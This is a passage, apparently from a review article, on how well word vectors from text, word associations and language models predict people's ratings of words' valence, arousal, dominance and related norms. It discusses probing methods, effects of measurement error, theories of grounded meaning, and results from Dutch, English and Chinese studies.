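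Now suppose the algorithm compresses each vector to its first two numbers. *Good* and *bad* become identical, with a cosine of 1, and no probe can distinguish them. If a study reports only similarities, a cosine close to 1 could therefore mean either that the vectors still contain information that separates the words or that the algorithm has discarded it.

Samenko, Tikhonov and Yamshchikov (2020), in *Intuitive Contrasting Map for Antonym Embeddings*, tested vectors from word2vec, GloVe and fastText. The cosine between two words' vectors did little to separate synonyms from antonyms. The researchers then trained a classifier to tell synonyms from antonyms using both words' vectors, and tested it on unseen words. Its accuracy was between 0.65 and 0.73, which is modest, since always guessing the more common answer would be right at least half the time. They also trained a small neural network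 to move synonyms closer together and antonyms further apart. With the new vectors, accuracy on unseen words rose to between 0.75 and 0.88.

The network's only information about the unseen words was their original vectors, so those vectors must have contained clues to the difference. But the network and the classifier were both more flexible than a weighted sum, so the experiment doesn't show how easy those clues were to extract.

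Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, found a sharper contrast between cosine and a probe in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta. The cosine between the model's vectors for two words was a poor guide to whether the words were synonyms or antonyms. For the probe, Diera and Scherp put the pairs into short sentences such as "The word A relates to B". The probe classified each pair as synonyms, antonyms, a word and a more general term, a word and a more specific term, or unrelated words. At the model's best layer, the probe classified 98% of the antonym pairs correctly. In two much smaller models, Pythia-70M and GPT-2, the best results for antonyms were 68% and 73%.

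However, the probe classified pairs, and a model that processes both words in one sentence may infer that they are opposites while processing it. Spelling could also help with pairs like *formal* and *informal*. Most importantly, a probe can detect that *good* and *bad* are opposites without detecting which of them is pleasant. Researchers need to probe the vectors of single words for valence to test that.

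### What a model contains, reports and uses

A language model's stated ratings may contain less information than its internal vectors. If a model must reply with a whole number from 1 to 9, it may give 2 to both *drizzle* and *toothache* even though its vectors distinguish them. It may also interpret an ambiguous question, such as the one about dominance, differently from the human raters.

The natural test is to compare the model's stated ratings with predictions from its internal vectors. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) compared them in two of Google's Gemma models and found that, for some properties, the best-matching internal feature tracked human ratings more closely than the model's own answers did. But such a comparison can favour the internal measure, because researchers use human ratings to fit a probe or to pick the best of many internal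 features, while the model answers without seeing any ratings. A fairer test would show the model some rated words first, and would score both methods on words not used to fit the probe or choose the feature.

Whether a model uses the information unprompted is a separate question. Testing this requires a task that never mentions the property but in which people's responses depend on it. Property generation is one candidate, because a person asked what comes to mind for *justice* may mention anger or relief without being asked about feelings. Chlapanis and colleagues report that the best of 21 models reached an average correlation of about 0.76 with people when rating words, but that no model exceeded 0.38 when listing properties of abstract words.

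Despite a gap like that, the model may still use information about valence in its other output. It may leave feelings out of a list of properties because its training favoured answers that read like a dictionary. A stronger test would be to change the model's internal signal for valence and check whether its behaviour changes on tasks that never mention feelings.

### Why added variance does not prove a new dimension

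In many studies, researchers predict a norm from text vectors, then add association vectors and find that the variance explained goes up. This increase can appear even when both sources measure exactly the same thing, so it does not alone show that associations contain a kind of information that text lacks.

Suppose text and associations each yield an estimate of a word's true valence, and each estimate equals the true value plus random error of its own. Let each have a reliability of 0.7, so that 70% of its variance comes from true valence and 30% from error. Either estimate alone then explains 70% of the variance in true valence. Averaging the two leaves the true part unchanged, but their errors partly cancel, which halves the error variance from 0.3 to 0.15. The average explains

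$$\frac{0.7}{0.7+0.15}\approx0.82$$

or 82%. This is the Spearman–Brown formula at work, just as when researchers add more raters. The second source has added 12 percentage points although it contains nothing of a different kind.

Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, use ice cream sales to illustrate the general problem. More people die in swimming pools on days when more ice cream is sold, because hot weather increases both. In simulated data for 120 days, ice cream sales and deaths correlated at 0.49. Controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.40, reduced the correlation only to 0.33. It vanished only when they controlled for the actual temperature. In 92% of 10,000 simulations, ice cream sales falsely appeared to predict deaths independently of heat.

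A larger sample makes this worse, because it gives a test more power to detect the confounding that the noisy control did not remove. In another of Westfall and Yarkoni's examples, two measures of a single quantity each have a reliability of 0.8. With only 300 cases, a standard analysis wrongly indicates more than 65% of the time that they measure two different things. Studies of word norms often include thousands of words, so a statistically significant improvement from adding association vectors is weak evidence of a new dimension.

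One remedy is to model the measurement error, which requires knowing or assuming how reliable each predictor is. Another is to add a control condition, as Hussain and colleagues do when they compare text plus associations with text plus a second set of text vectors. If any second source would help by cancelling errors, the second set of text vectors should help too, so only the advantage of associations over that control needs another explanation.

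The control is necessary, but it can fall short. Two text sources may make the same mistakes, because they draw on similar websites or because writers everywhere leave out the same things. If their errors correlate at *c*, the average of the two explains

$$\frac{0.7}{0.7+0.3\,(1+c)/2}$$

of the variance. With *c* at 0.5 this is 76%. If the errors of associations are independent of those of text, text plus associations still explains 82%, a lead of six points with only one dimension involved. The possibility is a real one, because in Hussain and colleagues' data, text vectors resembled each other about twice as closely as they resembled vectors from human behaviour.

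Such a lead may still reveal something that text lacks. If every text source places *dentist* too high on valence and associations correct the error, then associations contain information about *dentist* that those texts do not. But these would be errors about certain words on a dimension that text represents well overall. To show that text lacks the dimension itself, researchers would need to find a property that text vectors hardly predict for most words but another source predicts well.

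### Is feeling part of meaning?

Theories of meaning differ on whether such a property should exist. Distributional theories, as *Words and Worlds Both* (2025) describes them, extend the distributional hypothesis by deriving meaning from patterns of co-occurrence alone. On this view, a word's pleasantness is a fact about how the word is used, so enough text should reveal it.

Grounded theories object that if words connect only to other words, nothing connects them to the world, and learning them would be like trying to learn a first language from a dictionary. The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou proposed in 1999 that experience makes the connection. In his account, when a child meets a dog, the brain stores some of its activity from seeing the dog, stroking it and feeling delight or fear. Over many encounters, these stored traces combine into a concept, and the word *dog* becomes attached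 to it. The brain can later replay part of this activity when no dog is present, so thinking of a dog partly simulates meeting one, including the feelings.

Vigliocco and colleagues (2009), in *Toward a theory of semantic representation*, combine the two views. They argue that people learn word meanings from at least two sources, their experience, including their emotions, and the language in which words appear. Kousta, Vigliocco and colleagues (2011), in *The representation of abstract words*, add that what people see and do matters more for concrete words like *hammer*, while what they feel matters more for abstract words like *revenge*. In support, they report that abstract words tend to be more emotional than concrete ones, and that this explains why people recognise abstract words slightly faster once other differences are controlled. This is evidence that affect matters when people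 process words, but it doesn't show that text lacks that affect, since text could carry it too.

The main reply to the grounded view is that people who learn that funerals are sad by attending them also write about funerals afterwards, and mention weeping and condolences. *Leveraging Context for Perceptual Prediction Using Word Embeddings* credits Utsumi with the suggestion that language is a product of real-world experience, so its statistics indirectly contain what people learned from that experience. In *How Important Is Language for Human-Like Intelligence?*, Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2026) go further, arguing that a powerful enough system that learns to predict text must learn the structure that produced the text, which they describe as "the world through human eyes". Since people use language to convey how they feel, that structure should include affect.

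People who have been blind from birth know a good deal about colours, which they must have learned from language. Brain-imaging studies cited in the 2025 paper on perceptual prediction found that blind and sighted people both have colour knowledge derived from language, and that sighted people also have a sensory form of it. Valence could work the same way. A system that learned only from text might know which words are pleasant but lack the additional knowledge that people get from feeling.

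The reply shows that text can convey affect, but not that text conveys all of it. Writers choose what to mention, so how much affect their text conveys is an empirical question.

Another objection would remain however well text statistics predicted human ratings. Someone who has never been seasick could read enough sailors' memoirs to rate *swell*, *deck* and *horizon* much as sailors do, but still not know what seasickness is like. In *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding* (2025), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad raises this objection to language models. He accepts that models draw on texts "produced by grounded human heads", but holds that a system must be able to sense and act on things before its words can be about them. In *Language writ large* (2025), he suggests that some of the models' apparent depth may come from constraints inherent in human language at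 scale.

Harnad's objection concerns what understanding requires. A norm is a list of numbers, and two sources that predict those numbers equally well contain the same information about them, whether or not either source involves feeling. Human raters can also judge a word correctly without feeling anything.

Grounded theories also have difficulties. *The experiential basis of concepts* (2026), which defends a version of the grounded view, reports that patients with damage to the brain's motor cortex can still understand action verbs. It also describes a review of nearly 120 brain-imaging studies, which concluded that abstract meanings rely more on linguistic, emotional and social associations than on the body. Because of such findings, some researchers hold a weaker view, that bodily experience supports concepts but does not define them. The findings are less of a problem for the claim about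 affect, because the review found that abstract meanings rely partly on emotion.

A language model that predicted every rating perfectly would also not settle how people acquire meaning. *The body in language, the language beyond the body* (2026) argues that the success of these models does not discredit the idea that human language depends partly on the body, because each child learns to use language through their own experience. For example, a model could learn from billions of sentences what a child learns by burning a finger once. Perfect prediction would show that text contains enough information to recover the ratings, but people might still get that information mainly from experience.

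## How well does word co-occurrence predict the ratings?

The first researchers to predict affective ratings from text mainly wanted to avoid the slow, expensive work of collecting them. A program that could estimate ratings from a corpus would supply norms for every word in it. The researchers checked their estimates against existing human ratings, and these comparisons are the earliest evidence of how much affect text vectors contain. The estimates correlated with human ratings at about 0.7 for valence and between about 0.5 and 0.6 for arousal and dominance. Estimates from free associations did considerably better.

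### Averaging a word's neighbours

Most of these studies used the nearest-neighbour method. Suppose a researcher wants to predict the valence of *picnic*, and five other words already have ratings on a scale from 1 to 9. The numbers here are invented:

| | Cosine with *picnic* | Valence rating |
|---|---|---|
| sandwich | 0.62 | 6.8 |
| meadow | 0.57 | 7.2 |
| sunshine | 0.51 | 8.1 |
| wasp | 0.48 | 2.7 |
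| invoice | 0.06 | 3.5 |

The program ranks the rated words by their cosine with *picnic* and averages the ratings of the *k* closest. With *k* at 3, the estimate is (6.8 + 7.2 + 8.1) / 3, or about 7.4, which is good if people rate *picnic* at 7.7. With *k* at 4, the average also includes *wasp*, because text about picnics mentions wasps, and its low rating reduces the estimate to 6.2.

The program predicts each word's rating without using that rating, so every rated word can serve as a test word. Researchers then correlate the estimates with the ratings across all the words.

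Bestgen and Vincze (2012), in *Checking and bootstrapping lexical norms by means of word similarity indexes*, estimated ratings for 951 words from the ANEW list by averaging the ratings of each word's nearest neighbours. They built their word vectors with latent semantic analysis from about 12 million words of school and first-year college reading. The estimates correlated with people's valence ratings at 0.47 with one neighbour, 0.66 with five and 0.71 with 30, after which more neighbours made no difference. Averaging over more neighbours reduces the effect of any one whose valence is very different from the target word's. The best correlations for arousal and dominance were 0.56 and 0.60.

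Averaging also pulls every estimate towards the middle of the scale. People rated *love* at 8.72 and *hate* at 2.12, while the estimates were 5.71 and 4.09. This doesn't lower the correlation if it affects all words alike, since *love* still scores well above *hate*. The method was most reliable for words far from neutral. When Bestgen and Vincze divided the words into a more pleasant and a less pleasant half, the estimates put 77% of them in the correct half. When they left out the half of the words with estimates nearest the middle, this rose to 92%.

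Some of the largest errors occur because latent semantic analysis loses information that is in the text. *Innocent* has a rating of 6.51 but an estimate of 3.05, because its neighbours include *guilty*, *crime* and *jail*. *Debt* has a rating of 2.22 but an estimate of 5.62, because it appears in the same documents as *dollar* and *millionaire*. Anyone reading those documents could tell that the innocent person did not commit the crime and that the debtor is not the millionaire, but the algorithm records only which words share a document.

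Other errors have less to do with affect. Raters took *treat* as a noun and gave it 7.36, but it appeared mostly as a verb in the corpus, and the estimate was 3.42. *Maggot* got a nearly neutral estimate because it appeared mainly in science texts that describe the animal without disgust. *Tomb* got a mildly pleasant estimate because it appeared mostly in texts about ancient Egypt and archaeological finds. A different corpus might correct the estimates for *maggot* and *tomb*.

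### Projecting onto a direction

Another method needs only a few words whose valence is obvious. In the earlier antonym example, the vector for *good* was (3, 3, 0.5) and the vector for *bad* was (3, 3, −0.5). Subtracting *bad* from *good* gives (0, 0, 1). The two numbers for topic cancel, leaving a direction along which only pleasantness changes. Multiplying another word's vector by (0, 0, 1) entry by entry and adding the results gives a score called the word's projection onto that direction. *Excellent*, at (4, 2, 0.5), scores 0.5, and *bad* scores −0.5. Projection separates *good* from *bad* even though their cosine is 0.97.

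Real pairs of opposites do not cancel so neatly, since *good* also turns up in *good morning* and *bad* does not. Turney and Littman (2003), in *Measuring Praise and Criticism*, therefore used seven positive words (*good*, *nice*, *excellent*, *positive*, *fortunate*, *correct* and *superior*) and seven negative ones (*bad*, *nasty*, *poor*, *negative*, *unfortunate*, *wrong* and *inferior*). A word *w* scores its total similarity to the positive words *p* minus its total similarity to the negative words *n*:

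$$\text{score}(w)=\sum_{p}\text{sim}(w,p)-\sum_{n}\text{sim}(w,n)$$

If similarity means cosine and every vector has length 1, this equals

$$w\cdot\Big(\sum_{p}p-\sum_{n}n\Big)$$

where the dot stands for multiplying entry by entry and adding up. The score is then a projection onto the direction that runs from the negative words to the positive ones, multiplied by a constant that is the same for every word.

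In their largest experiments, Turney and Littman used web page counts instead of vectors. They used the search engine AltaVista to count the pages where a word appeared within ten words of words such as *excellent* and *nasty*, and measured similarity by pointwise mutual information. They tested the scores on 3,596 words that an existing dictionary labelled as positive or negative. Calling every word negative would have been right 55% of the time. The method's accuracy was 61% with about 10 million words of text, 76% with 2 billion and 83% with 100 billion. With the largest collection, accuracy was 95% on the half of the words with the strongest scores.

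The algorithm stayed the same while the text grew, so the extra accuracy must have come from information in the text that was too sparse to detect in a small sample. The method needs unusually large amounts of text because it gets information about a word only when one of 14 particular words appears nearby.

On Bestgen and Vincze's own corpus, the 14-word method reached a correlation of 0.52 for valence, against 0.71 for nearest neighbours. *Estimating affective word covariates using word association data* (Van Rensbergen, De Deyne and Storms, 2015) found a similar difference when it applied both methods to Dutch association vectors. With two words at each end of the scale, such as *pleasant* and *negative*, the correlation for valence was 0.79. Adding the neighbours of those words raised it to 0.86, while the nearest-neighbour method reached 0.91. For arousal and dominance, neither version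 of the method using words at each end of the scale reached 0.7, while nearest neighbours reached 0.84 and 0.85.

The weakness comes from choosing a few words by hand. A researcher can instead fit the direction to hundreds of rated words, as a linear probe does. In a conference abstract about 2,831 Dutch words, Vankrunkelsven, Verheyen and colleagues reported that a fitted direction and nearest neighbours gave nearly the same results. So a low score from a direction between hand-picked words is poor evidence that the vectors lack a property.

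### What the early text studies found

Two larger studies followed in 2015. In *Reproducing affective norms with lexical co-occurrence statistics*, Recchia and Louwerse used PPMI-weighted co-occurrence counts from a corpus that Van Rensbergen and colleagues put at 1.6 billion words. They predicted each ANEW word's ratings from the ratings Warriner and colleagues had collected for its neighbours. Mandera, Keuleers and Brysbaert compared several kinds of text vector and two prediction methods. The best combination in their study, according to Vankrunkelsven and colleagues, was word2vec with nearest neighbours.

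| Text and vectors | Ratings predicted | Valence | Arousal | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 million words, latent semantic analysis (2012) | ANEW | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| 1.6 billion words, PPMI counts (2015) | ANEW | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| 385 million words, word2vec (2015) | Warriner and colleagues | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.60 |

The corpus in the second row is more than a hundred times as large as the one in the first, but the correlations are only 0.01 to 0.03 higher. This suggests that the nearest-neighbour method gains far less from additional text than Turney and Littman's method did, although other differences between the studies could also have affected the correlations.

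Noisy ratings account for part of the shortfall. Bestgen and Vincze note that their method did worst on the properties where raters disagreed most. In ANEW, the ratings of a single word had an average standard deviation of 2.37 points for arousal, 2.06 for dominance and 1.65 for valence. The reliabilities of Warriner and colleagues' norms make it possible to correct the last row of the table for this noise. Squaring each correlation and dividing the result by the reliability shows that the predictions explain 52% of the predictable variance for valence, 47% for dominance and 33% for arousal. Even after this correction, arousal is the hardest of the three to predict, and about half of the predictable variance in valence is unexplained.

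Some of that gap comes from having too few rated words to learn from. Van Rensbergen and colleagues describe another test by Mandera and colleagues, which raised the share of Warriner and colleagues' words available as neighbours from 10% to 90%. The text stayed the same, but the correlations rose from 0.61 to 0.72 for valence, from 0.37 to 0.51 for arousal and from 0.51 to 0.61 for dominance.

Recchia and Louwerse say their correlations are about as high as those between men's and women's ratings, between age groups and between languages. That comparison makes the text vectors look better than they are, because each group's average comes from only some of the raters and is noisier than the full norm.

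### Social and emotional attributes

Valence, arousal and dominance leave out most of what the ratings cover. Binder and colleagues' 65 properties include social interaction, communication, needs, drives and separate emotions such as anger, fear and surprise. *Raspberry* scores 4.1 for pleasantness and 0.2 for anger, while *ire* scores 0.1 for pleasantness and 5.0 for anger.

These ratings cover only 535 words, so the choice of prediction method makes an enormous difference. Turton, Vinson and Smith (2020), in *Extrapolating Binder Style Word Embeddings to New Words*, used five methods to predict all 65 properties from the same GloVe vectors. They fitted each method on 95% of the words, tested it on the remaining 5%, and repeated this for 100 random splits. The average variance explained was:

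| Method | Average R² |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum with no penalty on large weights | 0.03 |
| Weighted sum with a penalty (ridge regression) | 0.29 |
| Random forest (many decision trees combined) | 0.41 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.51 |
| Neural network | 0.61 |

The neural network's 0.61 shows that text does contain information about these properties. The first method missed most of it because it had to fit 300 weights to about 508 words, so it mostly fit chance patterns in those words. A researcher who had tried only that method might have concluded that text contains almost nothing about these properties. Probes limited to weighted sums can miss information in this way when there are few ratings to fit them to.

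Prediction scores reached about 0.8 for some properties but only about 0.3 for *slow*, and movement towards or away from a person was also hard to predict. When Turton and colleagues switched to vectors that also draw on a hand-built network of facts about words, the neural network's average score rose to 0.65. That gain came partly from human knowledge, so it is weak evidence of how much text alone can predict.

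In *Collecting and Predicting Neurocognitive Norms for Mandarin Chinese*, Qiu, Hsu and Chersoni (2023) translated Binder's words and questions and collected 15 sets of ratings per word. Their best text vectors reached an average correlation of 0.49 per property. The best-predicted group covered humans, communication, the self and thinking. Qiu and colleagues suggest this is because people learn abstract concepts mainly through language. Properties of space, time and number were among the hardest to predict, as was the pair of attention and arousal.

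In the same study, uncompressed PPMI counts, with about 350,000 numbers per word, predicted the ratings barely better than random vectors did. Recchia and Louwerse predicted valence well from PPMI counts by averaging the ratings of neighbouring words, so the likely cause is again fitting a vast number of weights to about 500 words.

In *Multilingual prediction of semantic norms with language models*, Peng, Hsu and colleagues (2025) expanded the Chinese ratings to at least 30 people per word and compared them with the English ratings on 59 shared properties. To predict the ratings, they fitted penalised weighted sums to fastText vectors and to vectors from two early language models, BERT and GPT-2. BERT processes the words on both sides of a position, while GPT-2 processes only the words before it. For these two models, they averaged each word's vectors over up to 500 Wikipedia sentences.

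In English, the average correlation per property was 0.59 for fastText, 0.62 for BERT and 0.59 for GPT-2. In Chinese, the figures were 0.41, 0.43 and 0.39. Context therefore helped little in either language. The Chinese scores may be lower because individual Chinese raters agreed only slightly with each other, and because many Chinese words appeared in fewer than 250 of the Wikipedia sentences, while nearly all the English words had the full 500. The gap is therefore not clear evidence that Chinese text carries less meaning.

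People in different countries also agreed more on some properties than on others. English and Chinese ratings of translated words correlated at 0.60 on average, but the correlation was above 0.75 for *social* and *pleasant* and close to zero for *surprised*. When Peng and colleagues fitted weights on English words and applied them to Chinese words through a multilingual version of BERT, the correlation for *surprised* was only 0.02. A probe trained on the English ratings could hardly have done better, since those ratings were almost unrelated to the Chinese ones.

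None of these results suggests that text statistics miss affect or social meaning more than other kinds of meaning. In the Chinese data, text vectors predicted how strongly a word relates to humans and communication better than they predicted any of the ratings for space or time.

### Associations against text

A correlation of 0.7 for valence is hard to interpret alone, because the remaining variance may reflect something that no representation of meaning could capture. In that case, text would already predict valence as well as possible. Testing a second source of vectors on the same words in the same way can show whether better prediction is possible.

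Vankrunkelsven and colleagues ran this comparison in Dutch on the 2,831 words that appeared in all their datasets. Their text contained 79 million words, with 74% from newspapers and magazines, 25% from web pages and 1% from film subtitles. They counted grammatical links between words instead of how often words appeared near each other. For example, *lawyer* and *judge* are the subject and object of the same verb in "the lawyer who lost the case blamed the judge", even though several words separate them. The association vectors covered 12,566 cue words.

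Everything after that was identical. The researchers weighted both tables with PPMI, found neighbours by cosine, averaged their ratings and left out each word's own rating. They tried every value of *k* from 1 to 50 and several up to 100. The best correlations were:

| | Associations | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Valence | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Arousal | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| Dominance | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| Age at which people learn the word | 0.71 | 0.64 |
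| Concreteness | 0.87 | 0.87 |

Associations predicted all three affective properties better than text vectors did at every value of *k*, so the result does not depend on the choice of *k*. Noise in the ratings cannot explain the gap either, because the Dutch affective norms have reliabilities of 0.96 or more and both sources were tested against the same ratings. The text vectors missed variation in the ratings that the associations captured.

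The Dutch dominance scale ran from weak or submissive to strong or dominant, according to Van Rensbergen and colleagues. That wording is closer to the power of the thing a word names than to the rater's own sense of control, so the dominance result, which is the largest gap in the table, probably concerns power.

The researchers then tested whether the two sources missed the same variation in people's ratings. The association estimates explained 22% of the variation that the text estimates left unexplained for valence, 18% for arousal and 26% for dominance. The text estimates explained only 2%, 3% and 2% of the variation that the association estimates left unexplained. For concreteness, each source explained 6% of what the other left unexplained.

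These percentages are shares of the variance that text leaves unexplained. They understate what associations add, because the procedure first attributes to text everything the two sources have in common. Text alone explained 61% of the variance in valence ratings (0.78 squared), and associations alone explained 83%. Combining them would explain at least 83%, so associations add at least 22 percentage points of the total. The 22% above matches this only by coincidence, since it is a share of the remaining 39% and amounts to only about 9 points.

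At least for these vectors, the lopsided result shows that text contains little information about affect that associations lack. It does not establish that text lacks a dimension, because the text estimates could be noisier measures of the same valence.

Associations also predicted ratings better than text did in English, where Vankrunkelsven and colleagues used associations from 88,710 people and compared their results with the published text studies. On nearly the same words that Bestgen and Vincze used, associations gave correlations of 0.92 for valence, 0.74 for arousal and 0.83 for dominance. In a test modelled on Recchia and Louwerse's, the correlations were 0.89, 0.71 and 0.76, with far fewer rated words to use as neighbours. On Warriner and colleagues' norms, they were 0.86, 0.69 and 0.75. Dominance in those norms means felt control, so associations beat text on that version of dominance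 too. The English correlations are mostly lower than the Dutch ones, but correcting for the noisier English ratings makes the two sets almost identical.

### Was the text too small?

The Dutch study's corpus of 79 million words is small, about a twentieth the size of Recchia and Louwerse's, going by the figure Van Rensbergen and colleagues give. Turney and Littman's experiment shows how much valence a method can miss with too little text. Yet the Dutch text vectors did better than those in the larger English studies, at 0.73 for arousal compared with at most 0.57. More reliable ratings explain some of this, and counting grammatical links may have helped. The Dutch arousal scale also ran from passive or calm to active or aroused, and writers may reveal more about how active something is than about how excited it makes them.

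Van Rensbergen and colleagues note that 3.7 million association responses outperformed more than a billion words of text. They explain that writers leave out what their readers already know, and that nearly every association reflects a meaningful link, while much of the co-occurrence in text is incidental. If they are right, a method that better separated meaningful from incidental co-occurrence, or averaged over vastly more text, could close some of the gap. Vankrunkelsven and colleagues doubted that a newer algorithm would help much, because word2vec had predicted people's similarity judgements about as well as PPMI counts did. Their evidence covered five properties and the algorithms of 2018, whereas Hussain and colleagues later compared text with behaviour across 292 norms.

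### Is it only that both are human judgements?

One objection to the comparison is that word associations and ratings are both human responses to words, while text is not. A person who feels sad on seeing *funeral* may write *sad* in an association task and choose a low number in a rating task. The association vectors would then predict the rating because both tasks set off the same reaction, which text lacks.

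Vankrunkelsven and colleagues raise this objection themselves. They reply that if it were the whole explanation, word associations should also predict concreteness better than text co-occurrence does, because people rate concreteness in much the same way. Instead, both sources reached a correlation of 0.87. Unreliable ratings don't explain the tie, because the concreteness ratings have a reliability of at least 0.91, which would allow a correlation of about 0.95.

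This answers the general form of the objection well. Being a human response does not by itself make a dataset better at predicting ratings. But associations could still share a process with affective ratings alone. Warriner and colleagues asked for a first, immediate reaction, which is also what an association task collects. Judging whether *justice* is concrete takes a moment's thought about what the word refers to, and few people respond to a cue with a remark about its concreteness. If a quick feeling guides both the association and the valence rating, associations would predict valence better than text statistics do and concreteness about equally well, as they did.

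Some evidence suggests that the advantage of word associations over text extends beyond ratings. Vankrunkelsven and colleagues cite an experiment in which people judged how related two words are, for pairs such as *apple* and *pear* or *frustration* and *envy*. Adding visual and affective information about the words improved predictions from text vectors but not from association vectors, which suggests that the associations already contained that information. These are still human judgements, though they don't require people to report a feeling.

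*The Nature of Word Associations in Sentence Contexts* (Planchuelo, Buades-Sitjar and colleagues, 2022) offers a different explanation for the pattern. The researchers gave 32 Spanish students cue words and asked them to write a sentence with each. They then paired every cue with the other content words in its sentence, which produced 12,484 pairs. The cue's valence explained only 5.7% of the variance in the valence of the paired words, and its arousal explained 2.8% of the variance in their arousal. But among the 1,657 pairs that also appeared in a database of Spanish free associations, the figures were 25% and 18%.

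People do put words of similar feeling together in sentences, but most of the words around a cue are there for other reasons. Free association picks out the minority of pairs in which the feelings match closely. It did not do the same for concreteness, where the cue explained about 1% of the variance in both sets of pairs. This contrast resembles the Dutch result, in which associations had an advantage for affect but not for concreteness. It fits the view that sentences contain the same affective links as associations, mixed with many others. It also fits the shared-reaction view, because a feeling about the cue could bring those particular words to mind.

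## What did people's word associations add to text vectors across 292 norms?

The Dutch comparison covered five properties and used 79 million words of text. Hussain and colleagues ran a far larger one, using the 292 norms in their psychNorms database and text vectors built from huge collections of web text. Adding association vectors to text vectors improved predictions of affect, agency, and social and moral relevance ratings more than adding a second set of text vectors did, by between 0.03 and 0.08 of R². The researchers released the study as a preprint in December 2024, and *The "Small World of Words" German Free-Association Norms* (Aeschbach, Mata and colleagues, 2026) still cited it as one.

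Hussain and colleagues mostly used the ratings as the target, measuring how well each kind of vector predicted them. The human data that did best compared with text were free associations, which people produce without rating anything. The study therefore doesn't directly test whether ratings add information to text. To test that, a researcher would combine ratings with text vectors and predict something else, such as how quickly people recognise words. The study can still show whether associations predict part of the ratings that text vectors do not. If they do, that part can't be random noise, because one group's associations could not predict the random errors in another group's ratings.

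### Twenty-six sources of word vectors

The researchers gathered ten sets of text vectors, made with algorithms including word2vec, GloVe and fastText. The text came from Common Crawl (an archive of web pages), Wikipedia, Google News, Twitter and film subtitles. None of the vectors came from a large language model.

Another ten sets came from what the researchers call behaviour. Five used free associations, three from Small World of Words and two from older collections. For two of these five, the researchers trained word2vec's algorithm on associations instead of text, so it learned to predict people's responses from the cue. The other five used judgements of how similar two words are, lists of properties, choices of the odd one out among three pictures, and two collections of ratings. One collection was Binder and colleagues' 65 properties, and the other has 11 ratings per word for how strongly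 people experience a thing through six senses and five parts of the body.

The last six sets came from people reading or listening to sentences. They include brain scans, electrical activity at the scalp and recordings from individual neurons. The researchers also included eye movements during reading, although they acknowledge that these aren't usually considered brain data.

After the researchers removed words that had no norms or no behaviour or brain data, each text set covered 32,800 to 44,400 words, each behaviour set 534 to 36,900, and each brain set 579 to 7,490.

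### Comparing vectors that have no dimensions in common

A researcher can't compare these vectors number by number, because the fourteenth number in a GloVe vector is unrelated to the fourteenth reading from a brain scan. Representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience, instead compares similarities between words. For each source, the researcher calculates the cosine between the vectors of every pair of words, then checks whether the pairs, ranked by cosine, are in the same order in two sources.

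Here is an example with four words and invented cosines:

| Pair | Cosine in text | Rank | Cosine in associations | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wedding, funeral | 0.60 | 1 | 0.20 | 4 |
| wedding, party | 0.50 | 2 | 0.45 | 1 |
| funeral, priest | 0.45 | 3 | 0.30 | 2 |
| wedding, priest | 0.40 | 4 | 0.28 | 3 |
| funeral, party | 0.25 | 5 | 0.05 | 5 |
| party, priest | 0.10 | 6 | 0.02 | 6 |

The Spearman correlation measures how well two rankings agree. If *d* is the difference between a pair's two ranks and *n* is the number of pairs, then

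$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}=1-\frac{6\times(9+1+1+1)}{6\times35}\approx0.66$$

The two rankings disagree only because of *wedding* and *funeral*, which occur in similar sentences but remind people of different things. Without that pair, the correlation would be 1. The method works the same way with real vocabularies, but 10,000 words make about 50 million pairs.

The average correlations between sources were:

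| | Text | Behaviour | Brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Behaviour | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| Brain | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.12 |

Text vectors resemble each other much more than they resemble anything else. Among the three sources most similar to each text source, 97% were other text sources. For behaviour sources, 93% were other behaviour sources. The algorithm affected similarity much less than the data did, so the difference between text and associations is unlikely to come only from how researchers process the two.

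The average for behaviour is harder to interpret. Two behaviour sources resemble each other only slightly more (0.22) than a behaviour source resembles a text source (0.20). Behaviour is a broad category, and picking the odd picture out of three has little in common with responding to a cue word. Some of these vectors also come from small datasets, and noise weakens every correlation. If the averages of 0.41 for text and 0.22 for behaviour were reliabilities, the attenuation formula would raise the correlation between text and behaviour from 0.20 to 0.20/√(0.41 × 0.22), or 0.67. That is certainly too high, because two sources of the same type differ for reasons other than noise, but the calculation shows that the raw figure of 0.20 makes text and behaviour look less similar than they are.

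None of this shows why the sources give different similarities. One set of vectors could have more information about pleasantness or spelling, or it could be noisier. To find out, the researchers predicted the norms from each source.

### Predicting the norms from one source at a time

Hussain and colleagues used ridge regression, which is a linear probe with a penalty on large weights. It chooses the weights *w* that make this total as small as possible:

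$$\sum_i (y_i-\hat{y}_i)^2+\alpha\sum_j w_j^2$$

The first part adds up the squared errors over the words used for fitting, where *y* is a word's rating and *ŷ* is the prediction. The second part grows with the weights. If α is close to zero, the probe fits those words' ratings as closely as possible, including their noise. If α is very large, the weights shrink towards zero and every prediction approaches the average rating.

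The best α depends on the norm and the vectors, so the researchers let the program choose it from values between 0.00001 and 100,000. They used nested cross-validation, which means that in each of the five rounds of fitting and testing, the program chose α without using the test words. If it had chosen the α that scored best on the test words, the score would partly reflect luck with those words. For a few norms that are categories instead of numbers, such as part of speech, the researchers used a similar method and a comparable score.

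The analysis left out any case with fewer than 20 test words. It also left out two behaviour sources (Binder and colleagues' ratings and the lists of properties) because too many words or values were missing. The score for each category of norms, such as valence, is the median R² of its norms.

The median R² was 0.38 for text sources and 0.22 for behaviour sources. The behaviour sources varied much more. Their middle half fell between 0.08 and 0.36, compared with 0.36 and 0.41 for text. The best behaviour source was a set of association vectors that the researchers made by applying PPMI and singular value decomposition to Small World of Words.

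The best text source outperformed the best behaviour source by 0.27 for the age at which people learn a word, 0.27 for part of speech and 0.19 for familiarity. The best behaviour source led by 0.15 for dominance, 0.09 for bodily action, 0.08 for goals and needs, 0.08 for arousal and 0.07 for valence.

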